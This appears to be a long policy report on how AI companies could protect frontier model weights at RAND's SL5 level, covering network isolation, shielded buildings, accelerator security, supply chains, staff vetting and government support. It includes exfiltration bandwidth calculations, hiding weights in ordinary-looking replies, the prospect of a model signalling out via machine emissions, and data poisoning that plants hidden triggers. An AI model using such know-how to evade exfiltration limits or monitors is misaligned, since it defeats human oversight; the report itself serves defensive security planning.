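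Whether a company can operate under a tight cap depends on how much data its models need to send out. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model work as researchers, each writing 50 tokens per second, and each token takes up four bytes as plain text. Together they would produce 16 megabits per second, and a thief using a channel of that capacity could copy the 2-terabyte model in under 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers cross the boundary, merging results, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. If nine-tenths of the text were reasoning, deleting it would allow a channel with a tenth of the capacity, and the theft would take about 116 days. A company could also move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but the draft calls for as little software there as possible.

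The same cap may rule out training one model across several sites. Sites that train together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the weights that each site calculates. A full set of gradients is roughly as large as the model. One 2-terabyte exchange would take 185 days at 1 megabit per second and 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, and a normal training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Engineers can compress gradients heavily, but a channel that could carry all those exchanges could probably also carry the weights.

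The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could swap gradients by courier once a day, or about 90 times in a 90-day run. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule, and they ask readers for better ideas. RAND's benchmark would rule out the couriers, because it limits any device that carries data out of the isolated network to a hundredth of the capacity needed for the full weights, and lets the weights leave only inside a special tamper-proof module. A company that wants SL5 may therefore have to do its largest training runs on a single site, and find enough electricity there.

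### Buildings that keep signals in

The draft borrows its building requirements from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on the rooms and buildings, called SCIFs, where it keeps its most closely held secrets. Every machine and desk with access to the SL5 Network must be inside a "red zone" built to the directive's rules. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell that also muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where secret material is left out, and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers.

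Much of the construction is meant to contain the stray signals that side-channel attacks exploit, such as radio waves and patterns in a computer's power use. Government engineers call such protection TEMPEST. The draft requires radio shielding and dedicated power equipment for the whole red zone, plus a second shield around each rack that processes covered models. The rack shield has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues also want the shielding to guard against a newer risk, that an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its machine's emissions.

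American agencies have had specifications for such rooms for decades, but did not write them for AI data centres. Every pipe and cable that passes through the shell must preserve the shielding, and an AI data centre needs far more power and cooling than an office for reading secret papers. Thiergart and colleagues think that ICD 705 may need updating and that AI data centres may need extra rules. The Task Force is now researching a version called "AI705", according to MATS. The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that red zones share.

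A company can add guards and better locks to a finished data centre, but adding shielding at that stage is expensive because the shielding has to be continuous. The company would have to strip the walls and floors and reroute the cooling and power lines, probably with the machines switched off. Under the draft, builders would therefore include the shielding in the original design.

Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Neither the draft nor RAND requires government accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Their doubt seems justified, since an officer whose employer has spent billions of dollars on a site will find it hard to refuse to certify it.

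### Chips that do not trust their host

An AI accelerator is the chip that does a model's arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). It sits in a host computer whose central processor (CPU) feeds it data and instructions. In an ordinary server, anyone who fully controls the host can copy the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that stay secure even when an attacker has taken over the host. The weights would arrive encrypted, only the accelerator could decrypt them, and it would encrypt confidential data again before the host could read it.

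Confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips provides part of what the draft standard calls for. The CPU first sets up a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the server's operator cannot read. The GPU then starts in a protected mode and encrypts its connections. Next, a remote service checks signed reports from both chips, a step called attestation. The model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only after this check. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a slowdown of about 1 to 8 per cent when running a finished model with 397 billion parameters on the company's Blackwell chips. The test did not cover training.

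Judged by the draft, the main weakness is that the GPU relies on the CPU for its security. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, specify that the host must have an Intel or AMD processor with its own confidential-computing feature. The protected virtual machine on that processor has full power to configure the GPU, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system. Anyone who breaks the CPU's protection can then attack the GPU.

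Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology have shown that this is a practical risk. SecurityWeek reported that they placed a device between a server's CPU and its memory and recorded the traffic. They could use the recording to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one and run AI workloads on it. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

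Sources conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the weights in their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) credits the new chips with memory encryption, but was written without access to one in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights are unencrypted there and protected by rules about which programs may read them, because encrypting every memory access would slow the chip too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights in GPU memory as "protected", which fits either account. *CloakLM* is more convincing because it gives an engineering reason. Thiergart and colleagues likewise assume that data has to be unencrypted during computation, so they ask for tamper protection on the compute cores and the memory, which could include wiping the data when the chip detects an intrusion.

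The draft also requires encryption on the links between accelerators, and hardware support for this is improving quickly. NVIDIA's older H100 did not encrypt the direct links between GPUs, while Blackwell encrypts them across groups of up to eight. VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin system encrypts them across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says the system's chips are in full production. Encrypted links stop an intruder from reading data by tapping a cable, but they do not by themselves make the accelerator independent of its host or resistant to someone who opens it up.

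Even if every operation on the accelerator carries a valid signature, a hostile host could arrange permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Current products have no defence against it, but the draft suggests two. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware (its built-in control software) checks that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a company could merge operations into larger programs and verify that none of these can leak data, alone or in combination. This second approach does not depend on the chip maker, but it makes more work for the company's engineers. The draft leaves open whether either would be practical for training and interpretability research.

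At SL4, RAND's benchmark already calls for confidential computing that withstands physical attack, so today's commercial chips fall short of that level as well as SL5. The chips would need this protection even inside a guarded and shielded building, because RAND wants each layer of security to hold after the others have failed, and an OC5 operation may well include an employee who is allowed into the room.

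Chip makers have to design these features into the chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Customers must therefore ask for them while the chip's architecture is still under discussion. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. An AI company has less control over its schedule in this stream than in the other three, unless it designs its own chips.

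### Parts and data from outside

An attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection on it. For most of the hardware supply chain, the draft refers companies to existing federal guidance, NIST SP 800-161. Companies would keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, use several suppliers where possible, and inspect critical components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Using several suppliers would be hard for AI accelerators, because few firms make competitive ones.

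The draft adds a test on delivery, in which companies would check a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. This would catch a faulty design or a bad batch, but it is weak against a careful saboteur. If an attacker had altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the company tested 1,000 at random, the sample would include an altered chip only about 10 per cent of the time. Even if it did, a well-made backdoor could pass all three checks. RAND's more demanding benchmark calls for hardware that the company has developed itself or that a highly reliable source, such as the national-security community, has vetted and recommended.

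Thiergart and colleagues treat incoming data as another supply chain. Training text, code, images and prompts can all carry hidden attacks, such as examples that train a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Everything from outside would first go into a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors would screen it there, and people would review all or a sample of what the detectors flag. The company would also record which detector version screened which data, so that it could rescreen the data when detectors improve.

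Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no detector yet works reliably against a skilled attacker. They still require the staging area and spending on research, though they don't know whether the research will succeed. A company could build the staging area fairly quickly, but it can't go back and screen data that a model has already learned from. If a poisoned document gets through, the company may never find out, and if it does, it may have to retrain the model. Similarly, a company without supplier records can't reconstruct who handled a chip two years ago.

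### What still has to be invented

The draft and RAND's benchmark both cover isolation, SCIF-grade buildings and limits on outgoing data. The draft goes further on sabotage, screening of data and the design of accelerators. It leaves out several of RAND's most demanding measures, including the strict limits on software suppliers, the ban on any way of recovering a lost key, and the formal verification (mathematical proof) of critical hardware. Perhaps this is because they don't have long lead times or because later versions will cover them.

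The draft also doesn't specify a number of security layers, whereas RAND asks for eight. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. If an attacker had a 50% chance of breaking each of eight such layers, the chance of breaking all eight would be 1 in 256. But independence is hard to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues note that someone who can modify an accelerator's firmware can switch off its memory isolation, its attestation and its encrypted data paths. By RAND's definition, those three protections would count as one layer.

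RAND's biggest request for new technology is a hardware security module that can hold an entire model. Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant boxes that store a secret key and use it on request without revealing it. With RAND's version, users could query the model and do limited fine-tuning, but the hardware would have no function for sending out the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals, but it knew of no existing example in 2024 and left basic design questions open, such as how to split a model too large for one module across several.

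Two years later the module was still on the list of things to build. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth and formal verification of security properties ninth. None of them was among the six most cost-effective areas, and cheaper projects such as a shared library of security guidance ranked higher on that measure. The participants seem to have thought these technologies important but expensive, and a company may put off such work.

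The agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people contributed to them. The first author of RAND's 2024 report is a senior author of the 2026 agenda, and security leaders from Anthropic and Google DeepMind advised on both RAND's report and the draft standard. Some of the agenda's authors also have a commercial interest. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and a fourth co-founded a start-up whose products are close to what the agenda recommends on formal verification. The authors disclose these interests, and RAND gave the disclosure to the paper's independent reviewers.

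A company could use existing methods to start on the isolated network, the buildings and the supplier records. Accelerators that defend themselves against their host would require a chip maker's cooperation and at least one more generation of chip design. Reliably detecting poisoned data would take a research breakthrough, which may not come. Only a company that wanted to prevent sabotage as well as the theft of weights would need that breakthrough.

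### Whether an SL5 model could serve the public

Under the draft standard, customers could not reach a model that runs inside the SL5 Network, because the network has no publicly accessible parts. A company could sell access to weaker models that it runs elsewhere.

RAND did not rule out public service, but said companies would need more research and development before they could offer it at SL5. The difficulty is the volume of outgoing data. Providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). RAND allows an isolated network 50 gigabytes a month, which a service sending out only 100 gigabytes a day would use up in half a day.

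RAND's SL4 limit looks more workable if it applies separately to each protected machine, as the wording suggests. For a 2-terabyte model, the limit of 25 kilobits per second would let each machine send about 800 tokens of plain text per second, and a company could add machines as demand grew. But an attacker who controlled 10,000 machines could take a different piece of the model from each and steal the whole model in about 18 hours, compared with 20 years through a single machine.

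Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the content of a model's replies instead of only limiting their volume. An attacker who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies by changing the choice of words. To detect this, a separate trusted server repeats the computation with the same random seed and works out how likely an untampered server would have been to produce each token. Repeated runs differ slightly even without tampering, for reasons such as hardware rounding, and a thief can hide data only within those differences. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic usable for theft. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out about 1 terabyte of data a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

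A thief who accepted a copy a tenth of the size would need only about 20 days. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the company must also protect. Rinberg and colleagues present the scheme mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as groundwork for SL5. RAND's module would protect the weights better, because a thief inside the data centre could not directly read them, but it does not yet exist. The inference facilities that RAND described in August 2026 would not replace it, since RAND does not recommend them for general use.

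For now, a company could not sell a model widely and keep it at SL5 at the same time. It could hold a new model in the enclave while the model is ahead of all others, then release it later. Once copies run on ordinary public servers, however, a thief could target those servers instead of the enclave.

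## Which requirements companies can meet alone and which need the state

A company can build most of the equipment in the draft standard with its own money and its usual suppliers. Other requirements depend on information, legal powers or attack methods that mainly governments hold. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues for these reasons that private AI companies cannot protect their unreleased models alone. The argument is much stronger for some requirements than for others.

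### Vetting staff

Under the draft standard, a company assigns every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to covered models and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights.

| Tier | Checks before access | Obligations the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and background checks | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
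| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The same, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Two-person approval, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which Thiergart and colleagues modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances. The company may check the answers only against sources a private employer can lawfully use. It repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

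Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but they doubt it is enough. They list whether private vetting can suffice for SL5 as the first of their three main open questions. They suggest that companies may have to involve the state through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

Their doubt seems well founded. A foreign service that plants an employee will choose someone with a clean criminal record, real qualifications and good references. The evidence against that person might be a record of a meeting with a known intelligence officer, and governments hold most such records. RAND's experts gave an OC5 operation a more than 80 per cent chance of placing an agent at an average technology company.

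Companies can reply that good procedures, such as two-person approval, make a single agent much less dangerous. Suppose 500 people can take part in sensitive operations on the weights, five of them work for the same foreign service, and the company draws a random pair for each operation. Both members of the pair will be agents about once in 12,500 operations. With 1,000 operations a year, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 8 per cent. If better vetting removed four of the five agents, there would be no such pairs. Two-person approval therefore makes up for some weakness in vetting, but not for a whole group of agents.

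The draft's building rules make the vetting problem larger. Every desk on the SL5 Network must be inside a red zone, and only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort. If a company had 1,000 researchers on the network and only 50 were SenL-5, each of the 50 would have to escort 19 colleagues. In practice, the company would need to vet most of its researchers to SenL-5, or the draft would need a looser rule.

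Mitch and colleagues describe several ways the US government could help. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which manages federal clearances, could clear AI staff whose work is of national interest even if they have no federal contract. It would keep checking them against criminal, financial and terrorism databases. Only US citizens could qualify. Alternatively, the agency could run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services, and report the results to the company without granting a clearance. This might work for foreign nationals, but the agency would first need new legal authority.

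The simplest option would be for companies to submit names to the government and receive a pass or a fail. American port workers already go through a similar check. Workers at chemical plants did too until that programme expired, and it identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who were seeking access. A pass-or-fail check reveals few secrets and need not exclude foreigners, so it seems to suit AI companies best. But government records can be out of date, and a wrongly rejected researcher may never learn why. A search for spies and terrorists will also miss employees who are careless or short of money.

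For AI companies, these ideas were still proposals when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026. Employment law limits what companies can do in the meantime. California, for example, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application.

Nevo also proposes that the state help protect employees. Companies would have clear procedures for telling government agencies about threats, and people who could undermine security on their own might get special protection. A company can hire bodyguards, but it can do little about a foreign intelligence service that threatens an employee's relatives abroad.

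### Warning of attacks

Governments can sometimes detect an operation before it reaches its target because they spy on the people planning it. A company can normally detect only activity that touches its own systems, and it may miss some of that. For SL5, the most useful warning would be evidence that a state had made stealing a particular company's model weights a top priority. If that company had prepared SL5 measures but not yet activated them, it would then know to do so.

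An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government gives companies too much technical data, such as signs of a break-in, which they can often get for themselves. The expert wanted more assessments that could guide executives' decisions. Other interviewees found it confusing to deal with so many agencies. Mitch and colleagues also warn that security teams may miss important reports if they receive more than they can process.

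Companies have their own sources of threat intelligence. Microsoft works with OpenAI to monitor attacks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats. CSET acknowledges that agencies will withhold some intelligence because sharing it could expose their sources. Giving company staff clearances only partly solves this, because cleared employees usually have to read the material in a secure facility (SCIF) and can't pass it on to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones running the network. Agencies can instead write a "tearline", a version that describes the threat without revealing how they learned of it.

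By 2025, the NSA's AI Security Center was offering defence contractors threat intelligence and free security testing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had run exercises with AI companies and published a guide to sharing information. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI companies and more intelligence work on AI risks.

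The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank that published Nevo's essay, called for much more government help in a 2026 report on automated AI research. It recommended that the FBI, NSA and CIA jointly track foreign spying on AI companies and help the companies improve their counterintelligence. The agencies' work would include operations to mislead the spies, under a classified White House directive. A company can plant false documents on its own network, but it has no authority to run an operation against a foreign intelligence service.

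### Testing against state methods

To test whether its defences would stop an OC5 operation, a company would need someone to attack it with similar means, including zero-days. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises that would do this. Some would start with an insider's login details to test what a rogue employee could do. Companies would have to quickly fix any critical problems the exercises found.

Mitch and colleagues explain that government red teams (testers who play the attacker) could go further than commercial ones because some use classified reports on how Chinese and Russian operators work, and because they can run longer tests. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, whereas CISA spent eight months testing one federal agency.

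Red teams are good at finding weaknesses, but they would need many years of failed attacks to show that few remain. Suppose a government team attacks four times in a year and fails each time. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 53 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still fail all four times in one case out of 20. After three years and 12 failures, the same calculation gives a 22 per cent chance of success per attempt.

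Zero-days also give the agencies a conflict of interest. If an agency uses one in a test and reports it, the vendor will fix the flaw and the agency will lose a way into its own targets. If the agency doesn't report it, the company stays exposed to any other state that has found the same flaw. Agencies will probably hold back their best zero-days, so even a government test may understate what an OC5 attacker could do.

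The gap between government and private testers may be narrowing. Microsoft and Google have their own red teams, and newer AI companies seem to hire outside ones. AI models can also find zero-days, and by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find one in the Linux kernel. But an OC5 operation also uses intercepted communications, human agents and pressure on suppliers, and private testers could not lawfully copy all of these methods.

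Companies may not want government testers in their networks. Mitch and colleagues say companies may worry about their intellectual property, their customers' privacy and the extra scrutiny that bad results could bring. They suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's defenders watch the attack as it happens. The government's capacity for testing is also limited, because military red teams are short of staff and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025.

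Governments have done more to test whether people can misuse AI models than whether spies can steal them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before that model's launch, in which the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others tried to get past the safeguards that stop users from obtaining dangerous help. This testing provides little evidence about whether a state could copy the weights.

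### Shielding and tamper resistance

Intelligence services know more than anyone about stray signals, because they collect them and try to keep their own equipment from leaking them. The Foundation for American Innovation's review of existing standards, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, concludes that the standards rarely recommend enough control of such emissions outside classified settings.

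A company can still do most of this work itself, because any builder can follow the existing government rules that the draft standard borrows. Checking whether the finished shield would block signals from the world's best receivers is harder, because most people who know what those receivers can pick up work for governments. A company can compensate without needing permission by spending more on a wide safety margin.

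Tamper resistance is a similar problem for chip makers. Nevo wants the US government to license or release some of its techniques and pay to fit them into ordinary chip design. CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would run laboratories that attack AI hardware. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund new protections until they worked in realistic tests.

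The government has reason to keep its tamper-protection techniques secret, because foreign engineers could buy commercial chips that use them and study how to defeat them. That would be a serious loss if American weapons relied on the same techniques. But engineers outside government can develop tamper protection too, as the makers of banks' security modules have done. Official secrecy therefore probably slows companies down and raises their expenses without making the goal impossible.

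Mitch and colleagues think the state could be an early customer. The Pentagon, for instance, could build prototypes of the large security modules that RAND wants for holding whole models. A chip maker might be more willing to invest in such a product if it already had a buyer.

### Certifying the site

American agencies accredit secure rooms to protect government secrets, which don't include a model that a company trains for its own business. This is probably why Thiergart and colleagues let a company officer certify the building, despite their doubts. A classified contract could bring in an official accreditor, but it would also impose the rules for classified work, including those on citizenship.

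Independent auditors might be enough. Mitch and colleagues describe an industry consortium that would accredit auditors, publish a register of certified models and withdraw certificates from companies that failed to correct faults. They expect it to set fairly lenient rules, because companies could choose not to join. An auditor hired through the consortium would still be more independent than the company's own security chief.

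Auditors also need standards to audit against. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how people use the weights and having four independent layers of security. They did not look at SL5, where the gaps are likely to be larger.

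Governments have supplied more of this kind of help than any other. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop on AI data-centre security, where Thiergart presented the SL5 draft and RAND gave a talk on SL3. NIST published a draft guideline on the subject the same month. Such documents help every company at once, and an agency can write them without access to any company's network. But they don't provide checks on new employees or tests that use zero-days.

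### Nevo's sprint and a government prototype

Nevo's "sprint" would bring most of this help into one national programme. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the agencies over two to three years. The work would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings, and shared services such as intelligence and red teams. Nevo argues that companies won't do enough by themselves because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind their rivals.

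The software part shows how much a state could do without taking over a company. The NSA and CISA would give AI companies better methods for finding flaws in source code and finished programs. DARPA would build on its existing programme for translating code from C, a language prone to memory errors, into the safer language Rust, and would make formal verification usable by non-specialist engineers. Companies could develop all of these tools themselves, but each would be paying for something its competitors could also use.

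The Commerce Department would trace hardware components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes where someone might tamper with them. It can ask the whole industry for records, while a single company can demand them from its direct suppliers but has much less influence over the companies that supply those suppliers.

The largest item is the government-owned SL5 data centre, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. In the feasibility study, CAISI, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy would compare converting existing sites with building new ones. The small pilot sites would serve government users and train the staff. In an emergency, they would also house any model whose developer discovered how dangerous it was only after training it.

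IFP's 2026 report proposes a smaller first step. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres would agree on guidelines for protecting weights, particularly at SL4 and SL5, and test them in a government facility. AI companies, chip makers or cloud providers could donate the hardware. Companies could move very sensitive weights there if necessary, and testers could study dangerous models with less risk of escape. For the later stages, IFP refers readers to Nevo's essay.

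IFP quotes RAND's estimate that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at enterprise scale. Even $10 billion would pay for about 29 of the larger version at the top price. RAND's estimate differs from Nevo's figure mostly because the facilities serve different purposes, and a full-scale facility would have to hold far more chips. IFP also quotes RAND as having "high confidence" that its design would protect weights for five years.

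If RAND is right that builders can start on such a facility with proven technology, a company could in principle build one. This weakens Nevo's judgement that a highly secure data centre is unlikely without government support, at least for running finished models. The industry could also afford it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that data-centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, although they might not spend it on security. A facility for training and research would be harder to build, because RAND's design does not cover those uses.

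State ownership would still have some advantages. The state could use military protection and counterintelligence, and it could hold models from rival companies that would not trust one another to store them. But putting several companies' weights in one place would give an attacker a single, very valuable target. Several smaller sites would avoid that, though each would need its own guards and vetted staff.

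IFP's prototype seems the better place to start. It costs about a thousandth as much as a programme of tens of billions of dollars, and it would show whether RAND's confidence is justified before anyone commits to the full programme. It would also give government testers a realistic target that contains no company secrets.

### What the bills would do

Congress has focused more on supervising AI companies than on helping them with security. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They would also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to IFP. These reports would help the department learn about some dangers sooner but would give the companies no new protection.

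Two other proposals would go further in supervising companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none was law in early December. Evaluators inside a company could spot weak security, but they would also add to the number of people with access who need vetting.

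IFP supports a bill that comes closer to practical help, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would protect companies from antitrust claims when they share threat intelligence. IFP wants this mainly to stop Chinese companies from training models on American models' answers, which is a different problem from the theft of weights. The MATCH Act, which its sponsors hope to attach to the annual defence authorisation act, deals with exports of chip-making equipment.

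California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish frameworks for managing serious risks, and SB 53 requires those frameworks to cover the security of unreleased model weights. This puts some pressure on companies to explain their security, but neither California nor New York can provide the kind of testing an NSA red team could.

### The case against relying on the state

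Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk given two months after the SL5 Task Force began work, said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would take coordination between industry and government, but also described several standard government methods as unworkable for AI companies.

US security clearances take too long for AI companies, which hire and reorganise quickly. Thiergart informally estimates that a very large share of their technical staff are not US citizens. The companies could not replace some of those in critical positions. Admitting only cleared citizens would therefore exclude people who build the models and perhaps some who defend them. They might join a competitor abroad and take their knowledge with them, which an air gap cannot prevent.

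Strict compartments would also slow research. In secret government programmes, people usually learn only what they need for their own task, but AI researchers often make progress by seeing a colleague's failed experiment or reusing another team's code. Thiergart thinks full compartments would reduce productivity too much to be practical. Most leading engineers would also refuse to move to a remote site in the desert. If security slows the leading company enough for a less careful rival to overtake it, the most advanced weights will be less well protected.

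Another objection is that the government has repeatedly failed to protect its own sensitive information. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, took a large collection of NSA documents. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people, including completed SF-86 forms. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools in 2016. The Cipher Brief cites a more recent Chinese operation that breached the State Department.

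These losses show the risks of the help that companies would receive. Snowden had passed the kind of vetting that AI companies lack. Government files on every leading AI researcher would list their debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which would help anyone who wanted to recruit or blackmail them. If an agency tested a company's defences, its report would show an attacker the best ways to break in.

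State help can also disappear. The chemical-plant screening programme expired and CISA's red team shrank, both for reasons unrelated to AI. A company whose SL5 plan relied on either would have had to find a replacement quickly.

Two disputes in 2026 raised a more serious worry, that the government might use its position against the company it was supposed to be helping. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the order.

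Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that the company considered minor. The order did not concern the theft of weights. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. Three days later, a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it, arguing that it could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026).

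The rule on employees matters most for SL5, because a company that relied on foreign engineers to run its weight enclaves could lose those engineers in an evening. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The other dispute was with the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*,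 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Both Nevo and IFP give the Pentagon a leading role in a secure data centre. Anthropic would have reason to hesitate before moving its most valuable weights into a building run by a department it was fighting in court. Other companies could also hesitate, because they might have their own disputes with the department in the future.

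These objections are strong against a plan in which the state clears the staff, owns the building and decides who may enter, but weaker against narrower help. A pass-or-fail check can include foreign nationals if Congress allows it, and a company can act on a warning about an attack without giving anyone access to its systems. A red team needs access, but a contract can limit what it sees and who reads its report. The NSA's losses show that even the best-resourced defenders can fail against insiders and other states, but not that a company would do better without drawing on what those defenders know.

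Companies would be wise to design their security so that they can keep operating if government help stops. For example, they could use state checks to supplement their own vetting, and keep the keys to the weights themselves. Losing government help would then make a company less secure, but would not force it to close its laboratory.

In the table, "state needed" means that no private substitute seems adequate against an OC5 operation. A company might still stop such an operation without the state help listed in those rows, but no one would have good reason to be confident that it would.

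| Requirement | Category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network, weight enclaves and limits on outgoing data | Company alone | The company controls its own network and can use existing methods |
| Shielded and guarded buildings | Company alone | Builders can follow existing government rules |
| Two-person approval, monitoring and ordinary background checks | Company alone | Employment contracts can cover most of this, within the law |
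| Tamper-resistant chips | Faster with help | Chip makers can develop them, but the government has techniques it has not shared |
| Checking shields against the best receivers | Faster with help | A wide safety margin can partly replace secret knowledge |
| Tracing parts through the whole supply chain | Faster with help | One company has little influence over its suppliers' suppliers |
| Independent certification of sites | Faster with help | Private auditors could do it once detailed standards exist |
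| SL5 data centre for running finished models | Faster with help | RAND's design uses proven technology, but nobody has tested it in a working facility |
| SL5 data centre for training and research | Faster with help, if feasible | Companies can pay for it, but its effect on research is unknown |
| Checking staff for links to foreign intelligence services | State needed | Governments hold most of the records |
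| Advance warning of state operations | State needed | It depends on spying on the attacker |
| Full test against OC5 methods | State needed | Private testers cannot lawfully copy all of a state's methods |

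## How secure the leading companies are now

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but not a capable state's standard operations, let alone its top-priority ones. The evidence for the exact rating is thin, but Anthropic's own publications support placing the company below SL4.

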